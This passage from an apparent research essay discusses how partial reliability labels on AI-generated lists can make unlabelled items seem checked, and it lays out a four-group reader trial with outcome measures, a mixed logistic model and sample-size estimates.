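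*SpanUQ* (2026), which describes a method for estimating uncertainty in parts of an answer, warns that readers may assume that unhighlighted text has been checked. The risk is greatest for errors the model repeats every time, because methods that compare repeated answers don't mark them.

The effect could be stronger in a list than in a news feed. One assistant writes all the items, so a reader who sees a warning on product C may reasonably assume that the assistant would have added one to product E if E needed it. A note such as "seller's figure", by contrast, describes the evidence and doesn't call the item false, but readers may not make that distinction. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) reports an experiment with labels on AI-generated images in which people became more receptive to false claims illustrated with unlabelled, human-made images. They also became more sceptical of true claims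 illustrated with labelled images, although the labels described only where the pictures came from.

How people interpret a label also depends on what they believe about the other items shown with it. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment with Airbnb profiles, all written by humans. Calling a profile AI-written lowered trust only when participants believed the profiles were a mixture of human-written and AI-written ones.

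The obvious remedy is to mark every item, with "not checked" as one of the marks. Pennycook and colleagues' second study supports this only indirectly, because its unchecked headlines had no mark. In the car comparison, people did about as well with red marks alone as with red and green. That doesn't settle the question either, because the tool had scored every measurement and the unmarked numbers did have a high probability.

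Readers might welcome a mark on every item. In a 2024 user study, *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions*, participants preferred the design that coloured every phrase by its factuality score. But they were rating a handmade example, and the study does not show that the design would have helped them make better decisions. The rewritten purifier list already gives every product a note, so readers don't have to guess any item's status.

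### A trial for annotated lists

A trial of annotated lists should give readers a task for each item. In the purifier example, they could decide which of the stated times to rely on when buying. Each participant might judge four lists of ten items, with an average of about three wrong items per list. The number of errors should vary, and some lists should have none, so that participants can't work out how many to look for.

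The researchers need to know which items are wrong, but the notes should come from the assistant under test, including its mistakes. If they attach a warning to every error by hand, they will find out only how well perfect notes work. Four groups would see the same items in the same order:

| Group | What participants see |
|---|---|
| Plain | No notes |
| Partial | Notes on weak items only |
| Complete | A note on every item, including "not checked" |
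| Shuffled | The complete notes, attached to the wrong items |

The shuffled group shows whether readers benefit from what the notes say or only from being put on their guard. If its members accept as few wrong items as the group with complete notes, accurate notes have added nothing. (The researchers would have to explain the deception afterwards.)

For each item, participants would choose "accept", "reject" or "can't tell", and they could search the web before deciding. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) offers similar choices in a test with inserted errors, where people can answer "No error" or "I cannot determine". Participants should earn money for correct decisions, because otherwise they may have too little reason to check carefully. They should also be free to leave when they finish, or they may have no reason to save time.

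| Outcome | How to count it |
|---|---|
| Wrong items accepted | Share of wrong items that participants accept, reported separately for items with a warning, a reassuring note or no note |
| Right items rejected | Share of right items that participants reject |
| Checking effort | Number of items they look up, and the share of those that are wrong |
| Time | Minutes per list, including searches |

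The test needs to count "can't tell" answers separately, because a group could appear to accept fewer wrong items simply by deciding less often. The test can end with a question about trust, but that question can't replace any of these measures.

To compare two groups, the researchers could fit a model of whether participants accept an item:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{accept})}{1-P(\text{accept})} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 W + \beta_2 N + \beta_3 WN + u + v.$$

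Here $W$ is 1 for a wrong item and 0 for a right one, and $N$ is 1 if the participant's group sees notes. The terms $u$ and $v$ allow for differences between participants and between items. If $\beta_2$ is negative and $\beta_3$ is zero, the notes made people more suspicious of both right and wrong items. If $\beta_3$ is negative, the notes made people better at telling wrong items from right ones. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) uses a similar interaction to detect whether explanations make people more confident even when their judgments are wrong.

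The number of participants depends on which effect the researchers want to find. Suppose the share of wrong items accepted varies between participants with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. By the rule of thumb used earlier for the layout experiment, detecting a 10-point difference takes

$$16\left(\frac{25}{10}\right)^2 = 100$$

people per group. The implied truth effect is harder to detect. It was about 6 points for false headlines in the sharing study, and each participant would see only a few wrong items without notes, so the standard deviation might be 35 points. Detecting the effect would then take about 540 people per group, or nearly 2,200 altogether. A pilot study would have to replace both guesses.

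The researchers also have to decide in advance how to weigh accepting a wrong entry against rejecting a right one. In the study by Irons and colleagues, readers given the whole article made fewer mistakes in total than readers given three paragraphs, but they seem to have accepted slightly more wrong entries. Leaving time aside, the three paragraphs are the better choice if accepting a wrong entry does more than about 2.2 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. This is probably the case for drug doses but not for board games.

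A developer might adopt the notes if, compared with a plain list, participants accept at least 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong items, reject at most 3 points more of the right ones, and take at most one extra minute per list. When only some items have notes, participants may accept more of the unmarked wrong items than they do when the same items appear in a plain list. If so, the assistant should put a note on every item.
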